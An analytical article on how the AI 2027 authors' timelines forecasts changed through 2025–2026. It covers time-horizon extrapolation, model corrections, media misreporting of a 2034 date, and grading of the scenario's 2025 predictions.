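The trend had steepened since 2024, but Kokotajlo was inclined not to count this as the predicted acceleration, because progress had also sped up on other benchmarks, including ones where nobody expected faster-than-exponential growth. He thought it more likely that the trend had steepened because companies had begun to scale up reinforcement learning from a small base. They could not keep scaling it at that rate once it took up most of their training compute, so he expected growth to slow towards its long-run average.

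Kokotajlo tested how much the assumption of acceleration mattered by making the trend purely exponential and leaving his other inputs unchanged. AC then arrived in 2034, five years later than with acceleration. When he also used the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent models, AC arrived in 2030. A forecaster who rejects acceleration can therefore still get an early date by assuming the recent pace will continue, but Kokotajlo expected it to slow.

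His test may also be unfair to the exponential view. It kept the other inputs the same, and he doubted that it should, because someone who believes in a constant pace probably understands a time horizon differently and might accept a shorter one as enough for AC. In the table above, a constant pace with a one-month requirement gives almost the same date as faster doublings with a 100-year requirement.

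METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), also by Kwa, reports a wider range. Changing the doubling difficulty growth factor alone could move AC from 2028 to 2049. Disagreement about this one input can therefore shift the forecast by more than Lifland's July revision, which moved his median by two years.

More data would help, but long tasks are expensive to build and to time. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That interval spans about three and a half doublings, or some 19 months of progress at Lifland's pace. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Lifland's 125 years is about 14 doublings beyond 16 hours, so METR cannot yet check most of the extrapolation.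 Kokotajlo feared that by 2027 METR would have given up measuring horizons, just when it would be important to know whether they were growing steadily or shooting upwards.

The measurements are also flawed within the range of task lengths they cover. Human times for most of the longer tasks are only estimates, and if these are consistently too high or too low, METR may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. The model uses the 80% horizon, which can fall even when an AI improves. METR fits a curve with only two adjustable numbers to all of an AI's results, so improvement on only the hardest tasks can flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon. Kwa still defended the long-run trend, in which the horizon doubles every six to seven months. The tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, so moderate errors in individual times hardly change the slope. This is a good reason to trust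 the past trend, but it doesn't show whether the trend will speed up or slow down.

Kwa's simpler model makes the forecast without using time horizons. It has eight inputs and directly tracks f, the fraction of AI research that AI has automated. Kwa assumed that people do the remaining work and that AI does its share so fast that only the human part takes time. Research labour is therefore 1/(1 − f) times as productive, which means twice as productive with half the work automated and 100 times as productive with 99% automated. He also assumed that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026 and would follow an S-shaped curve as effective compute grew, approaching 100% without reaching it. He left out accelerating horizons and AI's superhuman research taste.

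The median date for 99% automation was 2032. Later dates came mainly from runs in which ideas quickly became harder to find, or in which automation needed large gains in effective compute. Kwa concluded that simplifying the larger model did not change its results much, and that any reasonable model would put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or people deliberately slowed it.

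This is some evidence that an early-2030s forecast does not depend entirely on METR's graph. But Kwa spent only about 15 hours on his model, called its inputs educated guesses, and borrowed much of its structure from the model he was simplifying. He also thought it probably couldn't be tested on earlier years, because AI had automated so little research before 2025.

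## Why the new model gave later dates

The December 2025 model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model published with the scenario. The AI Futures Project compared the two by running each with all of Lifland's inputs set to their medians and noting when it reached the old milestone, the superhuman coder (SC). The April time-horizon model gave January 2027 if the time horizon doubles at an increasing rate and September 2028 if it doubles at a constant rate. The new model gave December 2031.

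Lifland's median inputs to the new model have the doublings getting faster, so the authors took the January 2027 run as the closer comparison and broke down the five-year difference:

| Change in the model | Effect on the SC date |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before SC | About 2 years later |
| New estimates of inputs, mostly about the growth of time horizons | About 1 year later |
| Slower growth in the leading company's computing power and staff | About 1 year later |
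| Experiment compute counted as an input to research | About 1 year later |

The new model's simulated median is about five years later than the uncorrected April model's. By December, the authors' corrections had already moved the April model's simulated median from August 2027 to November 2029, so a little under three years of the shift was new.

### The error about diminishing returns

The largest item in the table concerns the help AI gives researchers before it can do all their coding. In the April model, if AI doubled the pace of research, software efficiency grew twice as fast for as long as that help lasted. Lifland told AXRP that this simple approach was wrong because research has diminishing returns, meaning that each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

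To see how much this matters, suppose that without AI, a company's cumulative research doubles every two years. At the authors' median estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find, each doubling of cumulative research raises software efficiency about ninefold. The company then gets an AI that permanently doubles its research effort but never improves. The table shows software efficiency as a multiple of its level on the day the AI arrives.

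| Years since the AI arrived | Without the AI | With the AI, April assumption | With the AI, diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 82 | 33 |
| 4 | 82 | 6,600 | 480 |
| 6 | 740 | 540,000 | 5,400 |

With diminishing returns, efficiency at first grows twice as fast as before, then slows back towards its old rate of ninefold every two years. It rises 33-fold in the first two years, 15-fold in the next two and 11-fold in the two after that. In the long run, the company has about nine times the efficiency it would have had without the AI, so its lead levels off at two years. Under the April assumption, the lead keeps growing without limit, from two years after two years to six years after six.

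In the new model, the AI improves, so research effort keeps rising and growth can stay above its old rate. But a given amount of AI help brings the superhuman coder (SC) forward by much less than in the April model.

On AXRP, Lifland described an extreme case in which an AI makes research a million times faster than it would be with people alone, but algorithms are already almost as efficient as they can ever be. The AI would make very little progress then, though it would speed up research enormously if it were brought back to the present. Uplift compares an AI with people who face the same problems at the same time, so it can't be used to compare progress at two different dates.

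The April takeoff forecast avoided this mistake. The authors estimated how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next without the new AI, then divided that time by the uplift. If people would need three years and AI makes them five times as fast, the step takes about seven months. The three-year estimate already accounts for how hard the problems are at that stage.

### The path of uplift, and two missing limits

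Part of the two years also comes from a change in how uplift rises on the way to SC. The bug titotal found explains only half of the difference between the old and new intermediate values. The other half was a modeling choice. Even the curve Lifland had intended gave early AI more uplift than the new model does, because in the new model the coding tasks AI can't yet do limit the gains from the tasks it can.

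The April model had also counted only labour as an input to software progress. The new model adds computing power for experiments, and assumes that the leading company's computing power and workforce grow more slowly. Each change added about a year.

### How much was new evidence

The authors wrote that improving the model had changed their views more than new empirical evidence had. Their breakdown supports this: about three of the five years come from the model's structure. The clearest effect of new evidence was a delay of about 0.6 years, because 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than Lifland's April inputs predicted. The authors acknowledged that this figure leaves out some evidence for earlier dates, since Claude Opus 4.5 had just done well on the 50% horizon, which the model doesn't use.

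The later dates therefore came mostly from accounting for factors that already existed in April 2025, such as diminishing returns to research and the need for computers to run experiments, rather than from evidence that AI progress had slowed. A careful reviewer could have raised most of these points before publication, and Johnson and titotal raised some of them soon afterward. The time-horizon model's early dates were poor evidence about AI from the start.

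Lifland had half expected this, which is partly why his own April median of 2030 was later than either model's. He wrote in December that he was glad he had made that allowance, and that 2030 now looked more accurate than his preferred model's December 2028. Judging by the new model, his allowance was still at least a year too small.

The new date of December 2031 is almost the same as the one FutureSearch's forecasters got from the benchmarks-and-gaps model in April. The agreement is partly luck, because the forecasters had allowed more time for AI to go from doing well on benchmarks to doing real work, and hadn't corrected the treatment of diminishing returns.

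The new model could have undiscovered errors of its own. On 8 January 2026, eight days after publishing it, the authors fixed an issue in their comparison, which moved its SC dates slightly later.

### What the authors forecast in December 2025

Both authors also considered factors outside the model when making their forecasts. The table shows the medians each author got from the model with his own inputs, and his all-things-considered medians. The AGI dates come from the AI Futures Project's January 2026 record.

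| | AC, model output | AC, own forecast | AGI, own forecast | AGI, forecast of April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2029 | Late 2029 | December 2030 | 2028 |
| Lifland | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 | January 2035 | 2031 |

The three-to-five-year range applies to Lifland's version of the model. When a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog said the shift was from 2027 to 2031, Kokotajlo replied that for him it was "more like from 2027 to 2029".

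Lifland's own forecast for the Automated Coder (AC) was about a year and a half later than his model's, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes. He wanted to allow less for these than he had in April, because the authors had tested the new model much more thoroughly. He also thought a shortage of data might hold AI back. The model treats progress in data as proportional to progress in algorithms, which may be too optimistic if companies can't rely on AI-generated training data. He remained very uncertain, giving a 10% chance that AC would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2085.

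He made the opposite adjustment for AGI, putting his median a year and a half before the model's. He thought the model made takeoff too slow because it leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Together, the two adjustments make the gap between his medians for AC and AGI about three years shorter than the model's.

Kokotajlo kept the model's median for AC and widened the distribution in both directions. He gave a 9% chance of events "going crazy in the next year" and a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050.

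He intuitively expected an earlier date. He thought the events of *AI 2027* would happen roughly as described but take a year or two longer, and after the progress of the previous five years, he found it hard to believe that AC was more than five years away. He had some reason to trust his intuition, since he had written *What 2026 Looks Like* almost entirely from it. But he thought his intuition was probably wrong where it conflicted with the model, so he mostly went with the model.

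The model's date still depended partly on Kokotajlo's judgement. He had chosen many of the inputs himself, and the same equations gave Lifland a later date. The model combined Kokotajlo's opinions about separate questions, and he trusted the result more than his direct estimate of the date.

He also considered what AI still lacked, and thought the two most plausible limitations were that it did not keep learning on the job as people do and that it needed far more data than people to learn something. He wasn't sure companies had to solve either before AI could automate research. Frequent retraining might partly replace learning on the job, and an AI that learns from millions of deployed copies might make up for learning little from each example.

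As a rough check, he extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI companies, which was about $20 billion a year and growing about fourfold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. He gave this method some weight but trusted it less than the model. Fast-growing industries have always slowed eventually, and Lifland thought that assuming otherwise would be a really bad starting point.

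Kokotajlo added that he had private information pointing to somewhat earlier dates. He planned to review his forecast within one to three months and expected to move it earlier. A forecaster who expects to revise a forecast in a known direction should normally do so at once, and he did not explain why he waited for more information.

The new model also predicted a slower takeoff. In the April takeoff model, each doubling of AI's uplift took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, so progress accelerated sharply once AI did all the research. In the new model's median case, better research taste alone would not cause this acceleration, mainly because the authors now expected AI's taste to improve more slowly. The new model still gave a 38% chance that takeoff would be at least as fast as the April median. Lifland thought the new model's takeoff was somewhat too slow, so he raised his estimate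 of the chance of getting from AC to superintelligence within three years from the model's 43% to 60%.

### Technical objections and replies

Readers questioned the model's inputs and structure, and not all of their objections pointed to later dates. In a comment on the announcement, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), on the forum LessWrong, one reader called the required time horizon "complete overkill". Lifland had required 125 years, but the reader thought an AI with a horizon of far less than three years could automate so much coding that experiments and research taste would become the main limits. Kokotajlo agreed that 125 years was too long and said this was a big part of why his own requirement was lower. Another reader defended a long horizon as an allowance for tacit knowledge, which employees pick up at work and nobody writes down.

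The same reader noticed that changing how quickly doublings get easier also changed the length of takeoff, though the time horizon was supposed to matter only up to AC. A member of the team tested this by delaying AC in two ways. Making the doublings almost constant gave AC in January 2040 and superintelligence in March 2044. Lengthening the current doubling time instead gave December 2039 and February 2044. Takeoff took four years and two months either way, which suggested that the delay itself had changed the length of takeoff. When AC arrives later, computing power is growing more slowly during takeoff.

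On the project's blog, a reader pointed out that METR had tested most models with basic *scaffolding*, the software that gives an AI its tools and helps it keep track of its work. AI companies can build better scaffolding, and AI might help build it, so a shorter measured horizon could be enough for AC. The team replied that METR had since compared its scaffolding with products such as Claude Code and was more confident in it. The team still thought the concern was valid and could justify a somewhat lower requirement.

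A physicist objected to the assumption that time horizons will become infinite. If software engineers work for 40 years and spend a quarter of that time on engineering, nobody completes more than ten years of it in a career. He argued that an AI with a ten-year horizon would therefore already be superhuman, and that its horizon could keep growing at a constant pace without becoming infinite. Chess programs have kept improving steadily in this way since they overtook people.

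Kokotajlo agreed that steady exponential trends are much more common, but thought this one was an exception. He imagined plotting performance against time spent on a task. AI starts ahead because it is quick and knowledgeable, but people gain more from each extra hour and eventually overtake it. The AI's horizon is the amount of time at which this happens. If AI improves until it gains as much from each hour as people do, people never catch up, and its horizon is infinite.

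The physicist answered that performance doesn't rise in a straight line, because extra time helps less and less until it doesn't help at all. This weakens the simple picture, but doesn't rule out an AI that stays ahead at every length. His own proposal still gives a date close to Lifland's median for AC. At a constant doubling time of five and a half months, GPT-5's 26-minute horizon would grow to ten working years in late 2032. He thought a horizon of one month might be enough, which would bring the date forward to 2029.

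A LessWrong reader responded to the same assumption by pointing out that faster doublings let AI reach a given horizon with less effective compute, but don't necessarily let it automate coding with less. If forecasters think AC needs a certain amount of effective compute, and then learn that horizons will grow faster than they expected, they could raise the required horizon and keep the same date.

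Lifland replied that a very long horizon would be direct evidence that an AI was an AC. That reply works for forecasters who chose the required horizon by imagining what such an AI could do, but not for those who chose it by estimating where the current trend will be when AC arrives. Lifland added that a forecast based on coding uplift might well give an earlier date, because people reported much more uplift from Opus 4.5 than from its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5.

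Others doubted that progress should be measured against effective compute. One reader argued for a straight line over time, as in Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He found that time predicted progress in semiconductors slightly better than cumulative investment did. If AI behaves similarly, slower growth in computing power and staff should matter less, and it would delay the forecast by less than the year that the authors added for it.

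Another reader cited Nagy and colleagues' 2013 comparison of 62 technologies, in which cumulative production predicted progress slightly better than time did. The two measures did almost equally well because production had usually grown exponentially. Such data can't show which better predicts AI progress, where the forecast depends on what happens when the growth of inputs slows down.

The broadest objection was that recent progress might be a temporary burst, as Kokotajlo suspected of the gains from reinforcement learning. Companies had also been buying expensive training data and letting models use more computing power on each answer, and they could not keep increasing either at the same rate. A company might then have an AI that could do all its coding years before it could afford to use it. Lifland answered that his median doubling time of five and a half months was already slower than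 the recent trend. The definition of AC also includes a limit on cost, so an AI too expensive to replace the coders would not count.

In the model, AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows. One reader disagreed, arguing that researchers acquire taste from experiments and that it becomes outdated as research moves on to larger models and new kinds of data. If so, AI would have to keep running experiments to keep its taste up to date, and a shortage of computing power could slow takeoff more than it does in the model. The size of the effect depends on how quickly taste becomes outdated, which the reader said researchers still needed to measure.

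## How the later dates were reported and disputed

In November 2025, while the authors were still building the new model, Kokotajlo wrote on X that things seemed "to be going somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". He added that the team's timelines were already longer than 2027 when AI 2027 was published and were now a bit longer. He said he now told people "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". His median for AGI in August had been the end of 2029, so the new estimate was about half a year later.

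Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience at New York University, had criticised the scenario when it came out, and he treated the post as a retraction. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he wrote that AGI was not coming in 2027 or at any time in Donald Trump's second term, and that even Kokotajlo now agreed with him that it probably wouldn't arrive this decade. He also reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser at the White House, was angry at having been "sold a bill of goods".

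Marcus was only just right about Kokotajlo's view of the decade, since a median in 2030 means a chance of somewhat under 50% by the end of 2029. That median gives much less support to the claim about Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. A month later Kokotajlo still gave a 9% chance of events "going crazy" within the next year alone. His median was about the same as a combined estimate from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, cited by the AI Futures Project in December, which gave AGI a 50% chance by 2030. It was much earlier than those from a 2023 survey of AI academics, which were 2047 or 2116 depending on how the survey defined AGI.

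Marcus also repeated an objection from the spring, that the future was very unlikely to go exactly as the scenario described. This is true of any detailed story, and the authors agree. Lifland told AXRP that on the most important points, such as timing, misalignment and government involvement, they tried to write what they thought most likely. They also had to fill in many details that they knew were individually unlikely, such as the exact goals an AI would end up with. The objection counts against the story as a whole but does not affect the forecast of the date.

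His largest complaint was that the United States had built its AI policy, and was rebuilding much of its economy, around an idea that never rested on sound analysis. He wrote that podcasts popular in Washington had promoted the scenario and refused to let him reply. He thought such material was practically marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic, which can raise more money if investors believe AGI is imminent. Vice President JD Vance did appear to refer to the scenario in a May 2025 interview, which suggests it had reached the White House. But that doesn't show that policy depended on it, and the companies were giving similar dates themselves. The AI Futures Project noted that Anthropic and OpenAI, the most optimistic companies, talked of 2027 and 2028.

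### Whether 2027 had been the forecast

On 22 November the authors added a paragraph to the foreword of *AI 2027* "to prevent misunderstandings". They wrote that they did not know exactly when AGI would be built, that 2027 had been the single year they thought most likely when they published, and that their medians had been "somewhat longer". They linked the last phrase to an explanation of skewed distributions, in which the most likely value comes before the median.

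This reply is accurate, but it explains only part of the gap between the scenario's 2027 date and the new ones. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 in April, and he later changed his mind and moved it to 2030. Lifland's AGI median was 2031 in April and had moved to 2035 by November.

*AI 2027* made the distinction in April in its first footnote, which was attached to the opening sentence about the authors' "best guess". The footnote described the story as "something like our mode" and the medians as later, but gave no dates. It referred readers to the timelines supplement, which contained only Lifland's and Jurkovic's medians because they wrote it. In the comments on *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a forum post about titotal's objections, Kokotajlo quoted the footnote in the team's defence and then conceded that it did not give his own median of 2028.

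Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten was much clearer about the dates. He asked whether the team really thought things would move so fast and answered "Sort of no". He gave Kokotajlo's median as 2028 and wrote of "our 3-5 year timeline", which from April 2025 means 2028 to 2030. Kokotajlo also mentioned his later median in interviews. But someone who read only the scenario's front page would have seen it described as a best guess with the goal of "predictive accuracy", with the qualification about dates in a note.

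"Somewhat longer" is a fair description of Kokotajlo's one-year gap but a poor one of Lifland's four-year gap. "Our modal year" also simplifies, since Lifland had written in a forum discussion that most of the authors' modes were around 2027 to 2028.

Some forum readers doubted that the scenario's end date was the mode, because adding up the most likely length of each step can give a date earlier than the most likely one. Suppose two independent steps must happen one after the other, and each has a 50% chance of taking one year, a 30% chance of taking two and a 20% chance of taking three. Using the most likely length for each step gives a total of two years, which has a 25% chance, but the most likely total is three years, at 30%.

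Lifland answered that he had meant only the single most likely year for the superhuman coder (SC) to arrive. The team had forecast that date separately, so the way they wrote the story doesn't affect it. His answer doesn't cover later milestones such as AGI, which is the subject of the foreword's new paragraph. AGI comes months after SC in the story, and its most likely year could well be later than SC's.

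The title has no such qualifications. The team chose it with the help of a survey, in which Kokotajlo's first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", after his 2021 predictions. In hindsight he thought only his third choice, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better. A critic the team had interviewed early in the project said he had expected the year in the title to hurt their credibility once 2027 came, but hadn't told them. Kokotajlo replied that they would probably have changed it if he had. Others defended the title because it summed up the story and probably drew more readers than the alternatives would have.

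Lifland conceded to another critic that the team should probably have made its uncertainty clearer at release, or taken the time to move the story's dates later once Kokotajlo's median changed. The critic doubted that more disclaimers would have helped. He thought there were already enough, and that the exact dates, footnotes and long research supplements gave an impression of certainty that no disclaimer could undo.

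In mid-2025 someone asked whether the authors had honestly thought the timeline was that short. Kokotajlo said yes, and that he now put the 50% point at the end of 2028. As a rough guide to his view, the title was a year off, and it was considerably further from the view of the whole team. It also suggested a certainty that none of the authors had.

### The January stories and the date of 2034

The new model, published on 31 December, drew a second, larger round of attention. In the first week of January, the Guardian reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". Other papers, including the Irish Examiner, reprinted the story as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. According to the story, the authors now thought AI would probably code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and the new forecast set 2034 as the "horizon" for superintelligence.

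Other outlets soon reported the 2034 date. eWeek's *Leading AI Doomsayer Rethinks the Timeline for Humanity’s End* (2026) described superintelligence as "potentially emerging closer to 2034", and TechCentral.ie called 2034 its expected arrival. In the business magazine Inc, Sheridan's *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) stated that Kokotajlo himself "forecasts superintelligence will land in 2034". These articles share much of their material with the Guardian's, including the same remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, so their agreement does not independently confirm the date.

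On 27 January, Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Brendan Halstead published a correction clarifying how the AI Futures Project's forecasts had changed. They explained that the newspapers had taken the new dates from the model's website. Until after the articles appeared, the site's opening page showed the result of a single run of the model, with each of Lifland's inputs set to its median. The inputs were labelled as Lifland's at the top left of the page.

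So 2034 was the output of one run of a model, before any adjustment for what the model leaves out. It was not either author's forecast. Lifland's median for AGI was January 2035, and his median for superintelligence could not be earlier, because any superintelligence would also count as AGI. Kokotajlo's date for superintelligence was probably well before 2034. His median for the Automated Coder (AC) was late 2029, and he expected superintelligence about a year and a half after that. This points to 2031, or somewhat later if we account for the long tail of slow outcomes.

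Some of the articles added errors of their own. The scenario has two endings, one in which humanity survives and a darker one in which AI kills nearly everyone by mid-2030. TechCentral.ie misreported that date as "the mid-2030s". Sheridan wrote that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027, but at that point in the scenario AI has only just surpassed the best human coders, and superintelligence is still eight months away.

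The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported both "about a three-year delay" and the 2034 date. These are inconsistent, because the scenario reaches superintelligence in December 2027, and a three-year delay would move that to the end of 2030. The three-year figure may have come from the delay of three to five years that the authors had given for the automation of coding.

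### The authors' list of errors

In their clarification, the authors named the outlets responsible for each of three errors. One of these outlets was the Washington Post, and the AI Futures Project recorded its article's headline as "The world has a few more years".

| Outlet | Implied that the authors had been confident of 2027 | Compared the old mode with the new model's output | Took Lifland's inputs for Kokotajlo's view |
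|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Daily Mirror | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent | | Yes | Yes |
| Washington Post | | Yes | Yes |
| Inc | Yes | | |

The charge that the papers implied confidence is fair in Inc's case but somewhat harsh on the Guardian. The Guardian's opening does suggest that Kokotajlo had set a date for doom and then moved it, though the story later describes 2027 as a "most likely" guess and mentions that some of the team had longer timelines. The Independent included the words "most likely" in its full article but dropped them from a short bulletin. eWeek tried to explain the uncertainty and wrongly reported that 2027 had been "a central estimate" at publication. People usually take that to mean something like a median, and Kokotajlo had just stated in his post that the team's timelines were longer than 2027.

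The difference between a mode and a model's output reflects any real change of mind, but also the gap between mode and median and the gap between the model's output and its authors' own view. According to the authors, The Washington Post also compared the old mode with the new medians that Kokotajlo had posted on X, which adds only the first of these gaps.

The newspapers' mistake was partly understandable. The authors' announcement compared an old model that gave 2027 to 2028 for a superhuman coder (SC) with a new one that gave 2032, so reports that automated coding had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s were roughly right about the models. They were wrong to present this as a change in what the authors expected. Lifland's own median had moved from 2030 for SC to mid-2032 for an automated coder (AC), a slightly different milestone.

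The authors accepted part of the blame, calling the comparison "wrong, but tricky" because they had not reported their old medians or new mode very prominently. They changed the website to open with Kokotajlo's inputs. They could have added Inc to the last column of the table, since Sheridan attributed 2034 to Kokotajlo more directly than the Guardian had.

One reader of the clarification suggested that the team adopt a fixed vocabulary for probabilities, as some intelligence analysts do. That might have prevented some of the false confidence, but not the confusion over 2034. The papers reported that number correctly but misunderstood whose it was and how the model had produced it.

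### The change in the authors' own medians

A like-for-like comparison uses the same person, milestone and statistic at both dates. The changes below follow the authors' convention of treating a year given without a month as the middle of that year.

| Median for AGI | April 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years later |
| Lifland | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years later |

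Both authors' forecasts had moved much later in nine months. But a reader who compared the scenario's date for superintelligence, December 2027, with the 2034 date reported in newspapers would have seen a delay of more than six years and attributed it to Kokotajlo, whose forecast had actually moved less than half that much.

The coverage also made a gradual change look sudden by presenting the December model as the occasion for a delay that was mostly already public. Kokotajlo's forecast moved two and a half years later in total, and he had announced about one and a half years of that by August and another half year by November. Lifland moved his median two years later in July and two more in November, when he saw early results from the new model. His January figure was slightly earlier than his November one, though the difference may come only from counting "2035" as mid-2035.

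The newspapers also misreported the reason for the change, an error that the authors did not list. The Independent presented Kokotajlo's remark about things going somewhat slower as his explanation for the December update, and the Guardian placed the same remark directly after describing the new forecast. He had written it in November, weeks before the update. Readers would have concluded that AI had fallen well behind expectations, but the update attributed more of the shift to better modelling than to new evidence.

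The clarification compared the delay with earlier changes in the forecasts. By the authors' reconstruction, Kokotajlo's median was around 2070 in 2018 and had fallen to 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021 and 2031 by April 2025. The earliest figures are rough. Kokotajlo's 2070, for example, is a guess based on a 30% chance he had given for 2040. Even so, the delays of 2025 reversed only a small part of the earlier shift towards sooner dates.

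A reader of the forum version, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*, was less interested in the argument about dates than in which facts or ways of thinking the authors had changed their minds about. As an example, he described how his own views had changed over the year. He thought AI's success at the International Mathematical Olympiad made some routes to AGI in 2026 or 2027 more likely, while the uneven skills that models gained from reinforcement learning made other routes before 2030 less likely. He also expected AI companies to earn more before AGI, partly because of rumours about models that keep learning after training, and so to build larger computing systems in the early 2030s. Overall, his median had moved only perhaps a year earlier, to 2032 or 2033. Lifland called the point "fair enough" and referred him to the reasons the authors had published with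 their dates.

### What outside experts made of the delay

Malcolm Murray, an AI risk management specialist who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, told the Guardian that many people had pushed their timelines out over the past year "as they realise how jagged AI performance is". Jagged performance means that an AI does very well at some tasks and badly at others that seem no harder to people. He thought that for a scenario like *AI 2027* to happen, AI would need many more practical skills that are useful in the complexity of the real world.

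The unevenness of AI abilities is a better reason to expect a later date for AGI than for automated coding. An AI could take over a company's programming and still fall short of AGI because it was poor at other tasks, such as visual work on a computer, where METR had found much shorter time horizons than in software. The authors' explanation for their later dates hardly involved unevenness, so Murray's argument for delay was separate from theirs.

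He also expected "enormous inertia in the real world" to hold back complete societal change. Andrea Castagna, an AI policy researcher in Brussels, made a similar point about armed forces. She said that a government with a superintelligent computer devoted to military activity would not necessarily be able to fit it into the strategic documents it had compiled over 20 years. These obstacles would do little to delay the scenario's first steps, which take place inside one AI company that is free to change how it works, but they matter more for the later ones. In Alexander's summary, AI has automated most of the economy by about 2029, which would require thousands of slower organisations to change within two years or so.

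Henry Papadatos, the executive director of the French non-profit SaferAI, questioned whether AGI was still a useful term. He said it made sense when AGI was distant and AI systems could play only chess or Go, but current systems were already quite general. This is a reason to forecast narrower milestones with exact definitions, as the authors had begun to do, although the additional dates made it easier for newspapers to mistake one forecast for another.

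The Guardian also quoted Altman, who had said in October that OpenAI's internal goal was to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and that the company might "totally fail" at this. Altman was talking about the automated researcher, but Sheridan took the remark as doubt about reaching superintelligence. OpenAI's target was more than a year earlier than Kokotajlo's new median for automating just the coding part of research.

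Both British papers quoted Marcus calling the scenario "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". He was criticizing the original publication, not responding to the new dates.

The Independent's headline, that AI could be the last technology humanity ever builds, came from Fazl Barez, a senior research fellow at Oxford who works on AI safety. He did not accept the project's timeline, though he thought it prompted useful discussion. His warning applied only if people fail to work out how to make AI safe, and he said how likely and how far away that danger was remained an open question. He was more worried about people gradually losing the ability to think and act for themselves as they hand more tasks to AI, which doesn't depend on when superintelligence arrives.

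## How closely events have followed the scenario

*AI 2027* made dated predictions for 2025 and 2026 about benchmark scores, company revenue, computing power and other measures. On 12 February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) published their first grades of these predictions in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August, the AI Futures Project put the figure at roughly 70% to 90%.

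### From a score to a date

The method treats the scenario as a timetable. For each prediction, it compares how fast things moved after April 2025 with how fast the scenario had them moving. If events that should have taken 12 months took 16, the pace is 12 ÷ 16, or 75%. It then combines the scores and stretches the rest of the timetable in the same proportion.

The scenario has no event called the Automated Coder (AC), but for this purpose the authors place it at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 75% of the pace, 21 months become 28:

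2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) ÷ 0.75 ≈ 2027.6

That is about the start of August 2027, which the authors call mid-2027. Other paces give other dates:

| Pace | AC | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the scenario) | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 60% | March 2028 | November 2029 |

Placing AC in January 2027 is a judgement. The scenario's superhuman coder (SC) arrives in March 2027, and if AC were placed there too, progress at 75% of the scenario's pace would bring it in autumn 2027. AC is the easier milestone, so an earlier date is reasonable, but the scenario doesn't specify how much earlier.

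### The grades for 2025

The first grading covered 15 quantitative predictions and stopped at the end of 2025. The results varied widely:

| Measure | Scenario | Outcome | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% | 19% of the predicted gain |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | About 116% |
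| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | 44% |
| Uplift in AI software research | Rising through 2025 | By the end of 2025, about where the authors had thought it began | 17% |
| Computing power | Seven separate predictions | Mostly as predicted | Mostly on pace |

The SWE-bench figure is a simple calculation from the scores. The revenue figure follows from two numbers Lifland gave later, 44% for valuation and 80% for the average of valuation and revenue.

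The largest training run may be the one measure of computing power that did not match the scenario. The scenario's public model in late 2025 took 10^27 operations to train, about 50 times as many as GPT-4. The authors' best guess was that no company had yet done a substantially larger training run than that of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. They were extremely uncertain because companies reveal so little about training.

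They also compared METR's 80% time horizon with a central path among the April model's simulation runs that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027. Progress was at 104% of that path's pace, but only 66% of the pace in the graph they had circulated in 2025, which contained an error.

The overall figure depends on how the scores are combined. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%. Treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because nearly half the predictions were about computing power. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower figures, arguing that most of their uncertainty is about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power. A figure of 58% puts AC in April 2028, while 84% puts it in May 2027.

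Most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 were accurate. AI agents that could shop or book travel appeared but struggled to find users, while coding agents spread quickly. The race between AI companies was closer than expected. AI 2027 put OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind, but in February the authors estimated that the lead among the top American companies was two months or less.

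### An independent grading

An outsider had already judged the scenario more favorably. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a forum post from early October, checked its predictions that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified and 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, in August. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released on 29 September, scored 82% and about 62%. On 3 October, an agent built on GPT-5 reached 70% on OSWorld. The post concluded that the predictions had come true about a month late. In the comments, its writer calculated that four months of predicted progress had taken five, which is 80% of the scenario's pace, and that at this rate events due in January 2027 would happen around June.

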